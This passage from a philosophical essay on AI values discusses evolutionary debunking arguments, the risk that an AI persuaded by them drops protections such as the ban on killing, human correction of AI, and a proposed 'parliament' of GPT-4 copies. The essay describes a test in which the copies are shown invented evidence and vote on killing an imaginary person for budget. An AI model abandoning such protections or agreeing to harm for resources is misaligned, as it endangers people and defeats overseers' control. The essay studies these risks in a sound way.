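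The main concern is evolutionary debunking arguments. Suppose you learn that you once took a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunkers argue that natural selection has done something similar to our values. They say it favored whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and that we have no reason to think this coincided with what is really good.

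Such an argument could be used against privacy. If the wish for privacy evolved, as Acquisti and his colleagues propose, we would have that wish even if privacy were not good in itself. This weakens the inference from a widespread wish for privacy to the conclusion that privacy is good in itself, though it does not show that privacy is worthless. Herder's ideal of originality is harder to explain this way, since people reproduced for a very long time without it.

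Doubts about human values are also a poor reason to fix the present ones in place, because the less reliable our values are, the more we need to be able to correct them. But the doubts make it less safe to assume that what people value after long reflection will be good. Someone who thinks all our values are unreliable cannot recommend a better target for AI, because the recommendation would rest on those same values.

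### Protections that should not move

An AI that is open to new goods might also become open to dropping old protections. Dale and Saad describe a case in which developers teach a system to reject prejudice against animals on the grounds that it comes from our tribal instincts. The system might then reject other values with the same origin, including the importance of friends and family. Losing these values could look like moral progress, even though friendship and family are among the oldest recognized goods.

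Dale and Saad conclude that AI should err on the side of changing its values too little, and that human overseers should be able to correct it. They reason that responding badly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding well would not make a dangerous AI safe. The argument from past omissions is compatible with their advice, because those omissions give us reason to expect additions to a list of goods but no reason to drop a ban on killing.

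Fixed protections can also entrench moral errors. A designer in 1700 might have made a father's authority over his daughter's marriage a rule that no argument could override. Protections that an AI may never reconsider should therefore be few, and people should keep the power to change them by a slow and public process. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, combines openness with fixed limits. The company wants Claude to approach ethics as an open inquiry and not to be limited by the errors of its time. It also wants Claude to keep a strong default toward conventional behavior, and it forbids a few kinds of action absolutely. This lets a model discuss a proposed new good freely without acting on it.

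Dale and Saad favor dividing power among a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agree. They sketch a test with three copies of GPT-4, one trained to argue as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict moral duties and one as a defender of common sense. The researchers would show the copies invented evidence that our belief that early death is bad is merely a product of evolution. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. A single refusal would block the killing.

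Such a parliament might stop many harmful innovations, because an argument that fools one member may not fool the others. It would be worse at noticing omissions, because three versions of the same model have learned from largely the same text and would probably all overlook a good missing from it.
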